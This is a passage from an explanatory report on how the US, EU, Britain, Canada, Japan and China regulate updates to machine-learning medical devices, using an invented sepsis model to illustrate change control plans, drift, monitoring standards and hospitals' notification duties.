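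Also limiting the total shift to 0.4 would stop the process at 18.3 predicted cases. That is within 10% of the 20 true cases, so a monitor with a 10% tolerance would stop alerting while the fault remained. The limit would also block a correct update. In the winter when sepsis doubles, the intercept needs to rise by 0.74, but with a shift of only 0.4 the model would predict about 29 cases a week when 40 occur.

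A limit on the size of the shift can't allow the winter correction and also block the false one, because the false one is smaller, so the plan also needs a condition based on the cause. For example, the plan could allow the software to update the intercept only while the share of patients without a creatinine result stays between 15% and 25%. The laboratory fault would raise that share to 60% and halt the update on the first day, but a winter with normal testing would not halt it. The guidance doesn't require such a check, but it calls for an explanation of how the manufacturer will ensure data quality and investigate data problems.

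The plan must also distinguish global changes, which are the same for every customer, from local changes, which depend on the hospital or patient. For local changes, the manufacturer should explain which local conditions justify a difference, and the labelling should describe each site's version. For example, a shared mapping for laboratory codes would naturally be a global change, while a shift in the model's intercept can be local because outcome rates differ between hospitals.

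Local updates require enough data at each site. The invented hospital, with 500 admissions a week, can estimate its intercept to within 0.22 after four weeks of labels. A hospital with 50 admissions a week and the same sepsis rate would need 40 weeks to reach the same precision. The likely error in its monthly estimate would exceed a monthly limit of 0.2, so many of its updates would reflect chance. A manufacturer could avoid this by updating each hospital's model only after a minimum number of sepsis cases.

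### The sepsis model under a plan

The following invented plan covers three changes to the sepsis model. The FDA recommends a table of this kind, which links every change to its methods:

| Planned change | Data | Re-training | Test before release | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept new codes for laboratory tests the model already uses | Recent messages matched to patients' charts | None | Converted values agree with the charts | Engineers, at all hospitals |
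| Shift the intercept by at most 0.2 a month and 0.4 in total | Four weeks of outcomes, with the missing creatinine share in its normal range | Intercept only | Predicted cases within 10% of actual cases on separate data | Software, at one hospital |
| Refit the model once a year with the same inputs | New admissions from all hospitals, with some reserved for testing | All coefficients | AUROC within 0.01 of the latest version and 0.02 of the original, with subgroup checks | Engineers, at all hospitals after shadow mode |

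When the laboratory starts using the second creatinine code, the share of missing creatinine values jumps, which blocks the automatic intercept update. An engineer finds the unread code and follows the first row of the plan. If the engineer forgets to convert the units, the test compares a value of 88 with a chart that shows 1, and the new version fails the test. Once the conversion is correct, the manufacturer can release the change, document it and notify users without a new submission.

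The hospital may have an easier option, which is to have its own interface convert each result and send it under the old code, leaving the device unchanged. The hospital still has to test the conversion, because a mistake there would harm patients just as much. But the manufacturer's plan covers only its device, so the hospital may be the only one checking the conversion.

The likely treatment of other changes depends on their effect:

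| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Fix a bug so that the device again works as the FDA authorized it | Usually document it without a new submission |
| Change the colour of a button without affecting how staff use the alert | Document it without a new submission |
| Refit the model within the planned limits | Release it under the plan |
| Add patients' age as an input | Could be in a plan if the manufacturer specified and tested it |
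| Raise the intercept by 0.74 when the plan's limit is 0.4 | Probably a new submission |
| Extend a model authorized for adults to children | New submission |
| Tell nurses which antibiotic to give | New submission, because the intended use has changed |

The FDA officials stressed that plans are only for changes that would otherwise require a new submission, so a plan doesn't need to cover small repairs. It is debatable whether the new creatinine code is such a change. It appears to be a minor data repair, but a conversion error could make a healthy patient's kidneys seem to have failed. Including it in the plan would avoid arguing about this during an outage.

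A narrow plan can delay a correct update, as the winter example shows. The manufacturer can't raise the intercept beyond the authorized limit without a new submission, and the winter might be over before the FDA reaches a decision. A wider limit, combined with a chart review before any large shift, would have allowed a faster response, but the manufacturer has to foresee this need when it writes the plan.

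### Departing from the plan

A manufacturer departs from its plan if it does not or cannot follow the plan, for example by releasing a model that failed an acceptance criterion or by testing a model on data the developers had already seen. The FDA warns that a departure would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", legal terms for a product that fails the law's quality and labelling requirements. Selling such a device across state lines is illegal, and the FDA can seek its seizure or a court injunction.

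A manufacturer does not depart from its plan by skipping a planned change, submitting a change separately, or making a small change that never needed a submission. It can therefore skip a planned update when it suspects a fault in the data. For the same reason, the plan should not force the software to release a new model after every drift alarm.

Changing the plan generally requires another submission. For instance, the manufacturer could not raise the limit on the intercept from 0.4 to 0.8 under its existing authorization. An authorized plan applies to a particular version of the device, so if the manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan, it must obtain authorization for the modified device and establish a plan for that version. If a manufacturer withdraws an inadequate plan, the FDA can still authorize the device, but later significant changes need separate submissions.

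The labelling should inform users that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized PCCP. As the manufacturer makes changes, the labelling should describe them, the data behind them and the device's current performance. The FDA also asks whether users can decline an update and whether the manufacturer will run old patient data through the new version to look for important differences. Rerunning the data could identify patients with a slowly progressing disease who need another examination, but for sepsis it would come too late for most of the patients the old version missed.

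### Devices with authorized plans

PCCPs for AI devices predate section 515C. In February 2020, the FDA authorized Caption Guidance, software that helps health professionals who are not ultrasound experts take usable pictures of the heart. Its manufacturer included a PCCP for future changes. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025), a law firm's account of a conference, refers to trends among devices authorized with PCCPs but gives no count.

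The number of PCCPs would not equal the number of devices that update themselves, because people can refit, test and release a model by hand under a PCCP, and the model stays locked between releases. In late 2024, an FDA official said that the agency had not authorized any adaptive AI device. That statement predates the August 2025 guidance, so it may no longer be true in October 2026.

Readers can look for a product's plan in the public summary of its authorization. The FDA recommends that the summary list the planned changes, the tests, the performance requirements and how users will learn of updates. Manufacturers can leave out trade secrets, so the summary may not show exactly how far software can change a model.

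### Monitoring after release

A PCCP sets conditions that an update must meet before release, but the manufacturer must also find out whether the new version works in practice. The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and effectiveness as they make changes. It asks whether they have a risk-based plan for measuring performance in real use and, if not, why they don't need one. A manufacturer without a plan could argue that its usual handling of complaints and reported injuries is enough.

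That argument would be weak for the sepsis model, because nurses can complain about too many alerts but nobody sees the ones the model failed to give. The hypothetical hospital would need outcome labels to discover that the model now missed 6 septic patients a week instead of 4. The need for labels is more urgent with automatic updates, since a new version may reach patients before any engineer has looked at it.

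In January 2025 the FDA published separate draft guidance on AI devices, covering everything from design to monitoring after sale. In it, the agency asks manufacturers to describe their monitoring plan when they apply if they rely on monitoring to control a risk. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Even a final version would only make recommendations and would not legally require manufacturers to monitor every model for drift.

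In September 2025 the FDA requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. Neither this request nor the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI set new rules.

Generative AI is difficult to fit into a PCCP. A manufacturer can specify that it will refit 50 coefficients on new admissions, but it may not know what another company will change in the next version of a language model. It could commit to testing each new version on the same 200 cases and releasing only versions that pass, but the FDA's guidance calls for a PCCP to describe the change as well as the test.

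One argument for relying more on monitoring after release is that tests beforehand can't include every kind of patient or request. If an error affects 1 patient in 1,000, a test needs about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one case. Many test sets are smaller than that, while the invented hospital admits 3,000 patients in six weeks. Relying more on monitoring could also get a useful fix to patients sooner, especially when the old version is already failing.

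In those six weeks, the error would affect about three patients, and somebody would still have to recognise it. For a rare tenfold overdose, monitoring is a poor substitute for testing the dose calculation before release. Monitoring also works badly when labels arrive late or the model's own alerts change them.

Hospitals and manufacturers may not have the means to monitor well either. Few AI tools registered with the FDA had monitoring plans, and even Mayo's team never collected outcome labels for Control Tower. If the FDA reduced testing before release without requiring better monitoring, it would lose evidence that manufacturers must now produce, and often there would be no monitoring data to replace it.

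It would be safer to allow faster release only for updates whose errors become visible quickly. The new creatinine code qualifies because software can compare every converted value with the chart on the first day. An intercept shift takes weeks of outcomes to check, so it needs tighter limits, and a yearly refit needs full testing before release. Section 515C authorizes the FDA to set different performance and notification requirements for each of these changes.

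## Rules in the European Union, Britain and other countries

In the European Union, two laws can apply to the same update. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 already covers the sepsis model as a medical device. The AI Act of 2024 will also cover it, but its main duties for devices don't start until August 2028.

In the EU, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organization that national authorities appoint to check products. A sepsis alert would need one because the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) places software that informs diagnosis or treatment above the lowest class. The EU has no central agency that authorizes devices as the FDA does.

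### How the AI Act treats systems that go on learning

The AI Act's strictest product requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which include AI devices that need a notified body. Under the Act, the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. Before sale, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements.

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the hospital that already has the system uses the new version.

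The same article exempts a learning system's changes if the provider specified them in advance and the first assessment covered them. The technical documentation must describe these changes and explain how the system will stay compliant. The sepsis model's documentation could set the same limits on automatic intercept shifts as the invented FDA plan. A shift within those limits would not be a substantial modification, whether a person or software made it. The winter correction of 0.74 would not be exempt.

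The exemption is written only for systems that continue to learn after sale. A locked model that engineers refit once a year may not qualify, but a change planned in the first assessment is still not substantial under the definition in Article 3(23).

Article 15 requires developers of learning systems to eliminate feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, or to reduce the risk of them as far as possible. Adam and colleagues simulated this kind of problem, with false alarms ending up labelled as true cases in the training data. Because the article covers only systems that continue to learn, it might not apply to engineers who refit a locked model every year on labels that its own alerts have altered, although the harm to patients could be the same.

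Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, notice anomalies, guard against automation bias, override an output and stop the system. It covers oversight of the system in use and does not require a person to approve each update. For example, a nurse can oversee a sepsis alert by dismissing it, but she can't see that an automatic update changed the model's intercept overnight.

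The hospital has duties of its own under Article 26. It must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent staff and monitor the system. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This matters for the creatinine fault because the hospital chose the new laboratory system. If the hospital has reason to think the model endangers patients, it must suspend the model and inform the provider and the authorities.

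Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, but sets no statistical test, sample size or drift threshold. A provider could meet the wording with either a weekly count of missing inputs or a full study of outcomes, but only the study would reveal a pure concept shift.

Under Article 25, a hospital that makes a substantial modification to a system becomes its provider, with all the provider's duties. If the invented hospital retrained the model on its own patients without a plan, it might have to arrange a conformity assessment. The 2026 amendments help a little by requiring the original provider to share technical documentation and known failure modes, and to give access for testing.

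### One retrained model, two tests

Under the MDR, a manufacturer generally needs the notified body's approval for a change that could affect the device's safety or performance. The procedure depends on the device's risk class. For older devices that still rely on pre-MDR certificates, the test is whether the design or intended purpose has changed significantly, and EU guidance counts a change to the algorithm as significant.

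The two laws therefore apply different tests to a retrained model. The MDR is concerned with safety and performance, while the AI Act is concerned with compliance with its own requirements, which also cover training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The likely results for the sepsis model are:

| Change | AI Act | MDR |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned refit that still meets every AI Act requirement | Arguably not substantial | Approval needed if it could affect safety or performance |
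| Refit that the first assessment covered | Not substantial | No new approval according to guidance, but the MDR has no such exemption |
| Unplanned replacement of the logging system, with identical scores | Substantial if it affects compliance on record-keeping | Probably minor |
| Extension from adults to children | Substantial | Approval needed |

The guidance in the second row comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents national authorities. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) announced it in June 2025 as answers to questions about how the two laws interact. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the group does not consider a change to be a change to the certified device under the MDR if the manufacturer specified it and the notified body assessed it at the start.

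That answer would remove the most awkward conflict, but guidance cannot amend the MDR, and a cautious notified body might still want to approve each refit. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* advises manufacturers to apply both tests explicitly to every change, although one notified body can do the assessment for both laws. The law firm Bird & Bird also expects the two tests to be hard to align.

### The dates that now bind devices

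The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the start of the high-risk duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028. Guides from 2025 often give the earlier date of 2 August 2027. The main dates are now:

- 1 August 2027: deadline for the European Commission's guidelines on applying the AI Act together with product laws such as the MDR.
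- 2 August 2027: deadline for Commission rules that limit AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection.
- 2 September 2027: deadline for guidance on post-market monitoring plans, with a voluntary template.
- 28 January 2028: deadline for the MDR's notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act.
- 2 August 2028: start of the high-risk duties for devices.

Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* describes the monitoring duty in Article 72 as in force with a grace period. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 72 itself, but it postponed the rule that classifies devices as high-risk, so the article probably has no effect on them before August 2028. The MDR already requires manufacturers to gather data on safety and performance throughout a device's life, so they can't wait until then to start monitoring.

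The rules due by 2 August 2027 could reduce some duties further. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the provisions on human oversight and feedback loops. This power does not cover Article 26 or Article 72, so the Commission cannot use it to relieve hospitals of their duty to monitor.

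Devices sold before the new requirements take effect are also exempt until the manufacturer significantly changes their design. For example, if the manufacturer sells the sepsis model to one hospital in May 2028, it can sell the same model to others in 2029 without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include models for state-run hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

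The Omnibus does not define a significant design change. Adding a laboratory code is unlikely to qualify, but a full refit might. A manufacturer could therefore save money by leaving an outdated model unchanged, since a useful refit in 2029 might make the whole AI Act apply. A planned refit would probably be easier to defend than an unplanned one, though the text does not settle this.

### The proposal to revise the device rules

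These dates may change, because the EU is revising the MDR. Gleiss Lutz's *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* describes the European Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025, which covers medical devices and laboratory diagnostics. The proposal would give change plans a basis in device law for the first time. Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that notified bodies would sort changes into those that need no prior notification, those that need no prior approval and those that need approval first. Where appropriate, the manufacturer and the notified body would agree on a change control plan.

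For the sepsis model, a corrected code mapping might need no notification, an intercept shift within agreed limits might need notification but no approval, and a new input might need approval. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes this as an attempt to prepare the law for adaptive technologies. A Commission official told RAPS that the plans would make it easier to change software, including AI.

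Other parts of the proposal would reduce outside checks. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that risk-based reviews would replace the five-year certification cycle, and that notified bodies would audit manufacturers only every two years. Some software would also move to a lower risk class. When a model is updated frequently, renewal every five years lets an outsider compare the current version with the original. Without that renewal, protection against bio-creep would depend more on the limits in the change plan.

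The proposal would also loosen the link to the AI Act. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections, A and B. Products covered by Section A, including medical devices, must meet the Act's requirements directly. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products covered by Section B, and the product laws have to supply the other requirements. The Commission's text, which the Council of the European Union published, would move medical devices to Section B. Articles 14, 15, 26, 43(4) and 72 would then no longer apply directly to the sepsis model.

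Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) describes the Omnibus compromise of May 2026, which exempted machinery from direct application of the AI Act but gave medical devices only the more limited mechanism for removing duplicate duties. The device proposal has left open whether medical devices will also be exempted.

In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), Germany's TÜV association warned against taking devices out of the AI Act through this reform. Companies in the TÜV group work as notified bodies, so the association has a commercial interest in testing. But Stephen Gilbert, who studies device regulation, made a similar point to Medical Device Network. He considers the human oversight duties in Article 14 necessary for devices and does not want a long suspension. The objection also holds for hospital monitoring, because the MDR mostly regulates manufacturers and has no close counterpart to Article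 26.

The European Parliament is still working on its position. Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?* counts over 130 amendments in the draft report of July 2026. The health committee adopted a position on 3 December by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report. The committee wants to remove requirements that the two laws duplicate and have the Commission write specific rules for AI devices. It also wants to let some updates avoid a full reassessment, and it wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight.

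The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, with negotiations to follow with the Council, which represents national governments. Until those negotiations finish, manufacturers have to plan for August 2028 under the existing text.

### Britain

Great Britain regulates devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows EU device law. The MHRA supports change plans and has worked on them since it began a reform programme for software and AI in 2021, but the 2002 regulations have no equivalent of section 515C. A manufacturer can write a plan and discuss it with its approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, but having a plan gives the manufacturer no statutory exemption from review of a significant change.

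The UK government has been preparing further regulations on requirements before sale, which it calls the "pre-market SI" in a memorandum comparing British law with the EU proposal. One aim of the wider reform is to put more software into classes that need outside review, since manufacturers can currently certify much of the lowest-risk software themselves.

Monitoring rules have changed sooner. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling devices in Great Britain have had to run a planned post-market surveillance system and report serious incidents to the MHRA, usually within 15 days. These duties also cover devices with EU certificates. But incident reports, like complaints, rarely reveal a gradual decline in a device's performance.

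The MHRA has examined this weakness in its AI Airlock, a programme in which companies work on regulatory problems under supervision. Newton's Tree, whose software monitors other companies' AI products in hospitals, took part in the pilot. The pilot's findings support more continuous monitoring and a clearer division of work between manufacturers and hospitals. That division is hard to set by contract alone because each side holds information that the other needs, and the AI Airlock cannot create a legal duty to share it.

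In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026. These could lead to new law on change plans, but they will not have the force of law themselves.

### The joint principles for change plans

In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA issued five guiding principles for PCCPs:

- A plan should be focused and bounded. It covers specific changes within the original intended use, states how the manufacturer will test them, and includes a way to stop or reverse a change that fails.
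- It should be risk-based, which includes considering the cumulative effect of many changes as well as each change alone.
- It should be evidence-based, with measures that the manufacturer can justify scientifically and clinically.
- It should be transparent about the data, the tests and the response when performance departs from what the manufacturer expected.
- It should take a lifecycle perspective, so that monitoring and risk management continue after release.

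The principles are not binding, and they leave out the numbers, which cause most of the difficulty. Two regulators could accept the same five principles and still disagree on whether 0.2 is a safe monthly limit for an intercept shift. The principles are useful in practice because they let a manufacturer prepare one set of evidence for several countries. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a larger group of authorities, has since taken up the idea.

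The principle on cumulative risk is the most useful for automatic updates. It would apply to the false correction that builds up over several months after the creatinine fault. However, the principles include no instruction for manufacturers to find the cause of a shift before updating.

### Canada, Japan and China

Canada has put the principles into practice. Health Canada licenses devices itself, and manufacturers of higher-risk devices normally need an amended licence before making a significant change. Its February 2025 guidance on machine learning devices lets them include a PCCP in the application, with much the same three parts as an FDA plan. Once Health Canada has authorized the plan, manufacturers can make changes that follow it without amending the licence. The plan cannot extend the device to a new medical purpose.

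Since December 2019, Canadian hospitals have also had to report serious device incidents to Health Canada within 30 days of documenting them. This gives the regulator a source of information besides the manufacturer, but these reports depend on staff recognising that the device was at fault.

Japan created its pathway by amending its law on medicines and devices, with effect from September 2020. The scheme is known as IDATEN, short for Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice. It works in three steps:

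1. The manufacturer submits a plan of future changes, with the tests each change must pass.
2. The Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency reviews the plan, and the health ministry confirms it.
3. The manufacturer notifies the authorities before it makes each planned change, instead of applying for a new approval.

IDATEN requires manufacturers to notify the Japanese authorities before making a change, so the authorities have a chance to object. Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer can release the change and document it. Advance notice suits a yearly refit but would suit BLR very badly, because BLR adjusts a model after every outcome. The hypothetical hospital would generate 500 notices a week unless the authorities treated the updating rule itself as the approved product.

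China has binding rules on device changes but gives manufacturers less freedom to plan them. Its 2021 device regulations require a change to the registration for any substantive change that could affect safety or effectiveness. The Center for Medical Device Evaluation, which reviews applications, explained in 2019 how this applies to deep learning software. A changed algorithm generally counts as a major update. If only the training data have changed, the update is major when the difference in performance from the last registered version is statistically significant. In its 2022 guideline, the centre also tells manufacturers to keep self-learning functions switched off in clinical use.

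Comparing each version with the last registered one, rather than with the latest update, is a sensible protection against bio-creep. The significance test is a weaker part of the rule because, like the subgroup check described earlier, it lets a worse model pass more easily when the manufacturer's test set is small. A non-inferiority test would prevent this.

### The rules compared

The table sets these rules beside those of the United States, as they stood at the end of 2026:

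| Place | May a model update itself? | Who approves the plan? | What must be monitored? | Who must be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, within an authorized plan | FDA | Complaints and reported injuries, plus anything the plan requires | FDA about serious incidents; users about updates |
| European Union | The AI Act allows planned changes; the MDR has no explicit rule | Notified body | Safety and performance; hospitals must also monitor from August 2028 | Notified body about significant changes; national authorities about serious incidents |
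| Great Britain | No specific legal route | Nobody under a statutory scheme; approved bodies review significant changes | Safety and performance | MHRA about serious incidents |
| Canada | Only within an authorized plan | Health Canada | Safety and effectiveness, including incidents | Health Canada, by manufacturers and hospitals |
| Japan | Only within a confirmed plan, with notice before each change | Health ministry, after the agency's review | Malfunctions and safety information | The authorities, before each planned change and after serious incidents |
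| China | Not in clinical use | No comparable plan; the regulator reviews major updates | Adverse events | The regulator about major updates and adverse events |

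## Technical standards and the duties of hospitals

Device laws leave many working details to technical standards written by committees of manufacturers, regulators and other experts. These standards mostly describe the steps a manufacturer follows when it changes a product. None of the main published standards sets a numerical limit on drift, such as a maximum loss of AUROC. They also place few duties on hospitals, even though a hospital's own changes can cause a fault.

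### The established standards

ISO 13485 covers a manufacturer's quality system, the written procedures for designing, testing, changing and supporting its products. The manufacturer must review, test and approve a design change before putting it into effect, but the standard doesn't specify how accurate the new version must be. This process suits a yearly refit by engineers but is harder to apply when software shifts a model's intercept every month. A manufacturer could probably approve the updating rule and its limits once, rather than each shift, but the standard doesn't address this case. ISO/TC 210 (2022), the committee responsible for the standard, has discussed separate guidance for makers of AI devices.

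ISO 14971, the standard for risk management, requires the manufacturer to list the ways its device could cause harm, estimate each risk, reduce the unacceptable ones and keep collecting information after the device is sold. The manufacturer decides which remaining risks are acceptable. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), the final draft of a guide to applying this standard to machine learning, repeats the standard's definition of risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. For the new creatinine code, one hazard is a result in the wrong unit, and one control is a range check on each value.

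RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device* explains that IEC 62304, the software lifecycle standard, defines the processes, activities and tasks for developing and maintaining device software, and that AI needs additional activities for its data. Under the standard, engineers who add a laboratory code have to document the request, analyse its effects, test the new software and give the release its own version number. The standard does not cover the final check that the finished device meets its users' needs.

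A second edition of IEC 62304 is in preparation. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), it would replace the standard's three safety classes with two levels and extend its scope from device software to healthcare software. The wider scope could include a language model that drafts discharge summaries, even if the model is not legally a device. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that the July 2026 working draft puts its AI guidance in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements.

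All three standards depend on the manufacturer knowing about a change. If the hypothetical hospital's laboratory starts using a second creatinine code and nobody tells the manufacturer, the manufacturer will not start its change procedures.

### New documents on machine learning

In 2023 the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, published TIR 34971, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. ISO expanded it into an international guide, ISO/TS 24971-2, in June 2026. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a testing and certification organisation, describes what the guide adds. If a device's performance after sale affects safety, the manufacturer's risk plan should define:

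- what triggers retraining
- how often the manufacturer checks for drift
- when it restores an earlier version
- how it tracks versions of the device, the model, the training data and the test data

The guide treats planned retraining and continuous learning as separate options with different risks. NSF points out that the guide names drift thresholds without explaining how to choose them. One manufacturer could check for missing inputs every day and another once a year, and both could claim to follow the guide. NSF says this lack of numbers is arguably appropriate for a technical specification, but manufacturers have to find the numbers elsewhere.

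The guide also excludes devices that use language models or other generative AI. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers hybrids, such as the hypothetical hospital's language model that only marks admission notes for suspected infection.

The most relevant standard in preparation is IEC/IEEE 63685, on monitoring machine learning devices after sale. IEEE's *Standard for Post-Market Surveillance of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* covers additional requirements, metrics, methods and procedures, so it could specify what manufacturers measure, though perhaps not what result is acceptable. Two related documents cover earlier steps. IEC's *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2026) presents a specification for managing data, and DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) records a German public consultation on a draft testing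 standard.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Subject | Procedure or threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13485 | Published | Review, testing and approval of changes | Procedure |
| ISO 14971 | Published | Risks before and after sale | Procedure; manufacturer decides which risks are acceptable |
| IEC 62304 | Published; second edition in draft | Software changes and versions | Procedure |
| ISO/TS 24971-2 | Published in June 2026 | Retraining, drift and rollback | Procedure; manufacturer sets the thresholds |
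| IEC PAS 63621 | Published in March 2026 | Data management | Procedure |
| IEC 63450 | Draft | Testing of AI components | Not final |
| IEC/IEEE 63685 | Draft | Monitoring after sale | Not final; scope includes metrics |

Device regulators are also writing a joint framework through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). The draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) covers topics including monitoring, performance in real use and retiring a device. It is not law, but it may influence national rules.

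### What FHIR and code lists leave open

FHIR specifies where a laboratory message puts the code, value, unit, time and status, and LOINC defines what each code means. US certification rules for health record software adopt both standards, and ONC's *Certification Companion Guide* (2020) names FHIR Release 4.0.1. A supplier of certified software therefore can't rename these fields at will.

Two hospitals can follow the same standards and send a model quite different data. Each hospital decides which valid code to send. Both 2160-0 and 14682-9 are correct codes for creatinine, so a program that checks messages against FHIR and LOINC would accept every result from the invented hospital's new laboratory system. Each hospital also chooses its analyser and the unit, and its staff decide whom to test and how carefully they record the time of a blood sample.

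### Voluntary guidance and shared registries

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published joint guidance on the use of AI on 17 September 2025. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes the guidance as non-binding. The guidance covers topics including governance, data security, bias and the reporting of safety events. It also calls for policies on local validation and monitoring, according to the trade magazine 24x7, which describes the recommendations as high-level.

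In June 2026 the Joint Commission began offering a voluntary certificate for responsible use of AI, and CHAI published playbooks on putting the guidance into practice. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that the certificate covers a hospital's governance and doesn't evaluate individual AI products. A hospital with suitable policies could therefore hold the certificate while its sepsis model was missing half the creatinine results.

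Radiology departments can also compare their results with those of other hospitals. The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI, which collects AI results from participating departments and compares them with radiologists' reports. If agreement falls at one department after it buys a scanner but stays level elsewhere, the cause is probably local. If it falls everywhere in the same week, the manufacturer's latest update is a more likely cause. Agreement is an imperfect measure because radiologists who see the AI's answer may repeat its mistakes. A sepsis registry would be harder to build because hospitals would first have to agree on an outcome label.

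### Federal rules on decision support

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health record software. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) contains its requirements for software that supports clinical decisions. These requirements cover "source attributes", which are facts about a predictive model, such as how often its developer monitors and updates it.

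ONC is now removing that part through its HTI-5 rule, which it published on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* lists the deletions, which include the source attributes and the developer's duty to manage the risks of predictive models. ONC's reasons include developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information.

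The American Hospital Association opposed the change and asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians argued they would have to vet AI themselves without standard disclosures. Both sides may be right about the facts, since a nurse responding to a sepsis alert has little reason to look up how often the supplier retrains the model, while an engineer who has to monitor that model does have a reason to check.

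FDA rules still apply to models that are devices. For other models, hospitals will have to obtain the same information through contracts. ONC may return to the subject in its next rule, HTI-6, but has not committed to new disclosure requirements.

### How many hospitals monitor their models

The best available figures come from the national survey by Chang and colleagues, which ran from April to September 2024. Every US hospital was invited to take part, and 51% of non-federal acute care hospitals responded. Among 1,587 hospitals with predictive AI, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some models after installing them, including 58% that had done so for all or most. Another 18% answered "don't know", leaving about 3% that reported no such checks.

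These figures probably overstate how common continuous monitoring is. The question covered any evaluation after installation, so a hospital that checked a model once in its first month could answer yes. The chief information officer usually answered for the hospital, and nobody inspected the hospital's records. Hospitals would also give the same answer whether they counted a model's alerts each week or compared every prediction with an outcome label.

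Small hospitals are less likely to have the models at all. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals in a multi-hospital system. The share was 50% among critical access hospitals, which are small and far from other hospitals. Chang and colleagues also found that larger, urban and system-affiliated hospitals were more likely to check accuracy and bias locally. One difficulty of adopting the tools, according to Healthcare Dive, is the labour of governing and monitoring them.

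### Who must notify whom

The laboratory manager at the invented hospital knows about the new creatinine code before anyone else. Federal laboratory rules require a laboratory to tell its clients about changes that affect results or their interpretation. But the new code does not change what doctors see in the chart, and the model's manufacturer is not the laboratory's client. No general federal rule seems to require the hospital to tell the manufacturer either, so the contract between them has to require it.

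Under IEC 80001-1, a voluntary standard, organisations that connect devices to their networks should assess the risks of this kind of change before making it. This helps only if the hospital knows that the sepsis model reads creatinine under one code.

The EHR supplier has a clearer duty. Under ONC's certification rules, it must notify the hospital and the users of a certified interface before changing that interface, except in urgent circumstances. It must also give them a reasonable opportunity to adapt their software. A manufacturer whose model reads data through the interface counts as a user. HTI-5 removes two older interface requirements but keeps the main FHIR one, so the duty remains. The duty does not cover proprietary interfaces, which many hospitals still rely on.

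| Event | Required notice in the United States | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory starts using another valid code | Hospital to manufacturer, if they have agreed on it | Contract |
| EHR supplier changes a certified interface | Supplier to hospital and manufacturer | Federal certification rules |
| EHR supplier changes a proprietary interface | Whatever the parties have agreed | Contract |
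| Manufacturer updates the model under an authorized plan | Manufacturer to hospital | The plan and the device's labelling |
| Device may have contributed to a serious injury | Hospital to manufacturer within 10 working days | FDA reporting rules |
| Device may have contributed to a death | Hospital to manufacturer and FDA within 10 working days | FDA reporting rules |

The last two duties begin only when somebody suspects a problem with the device. A doctor who treats a patient for late sepsis may never learn that the model lacked a creatinine result. From August 2028, the EU AI Act will require hospitals to monitor high-risk systems, but American hospitals have no equivalent general duty.

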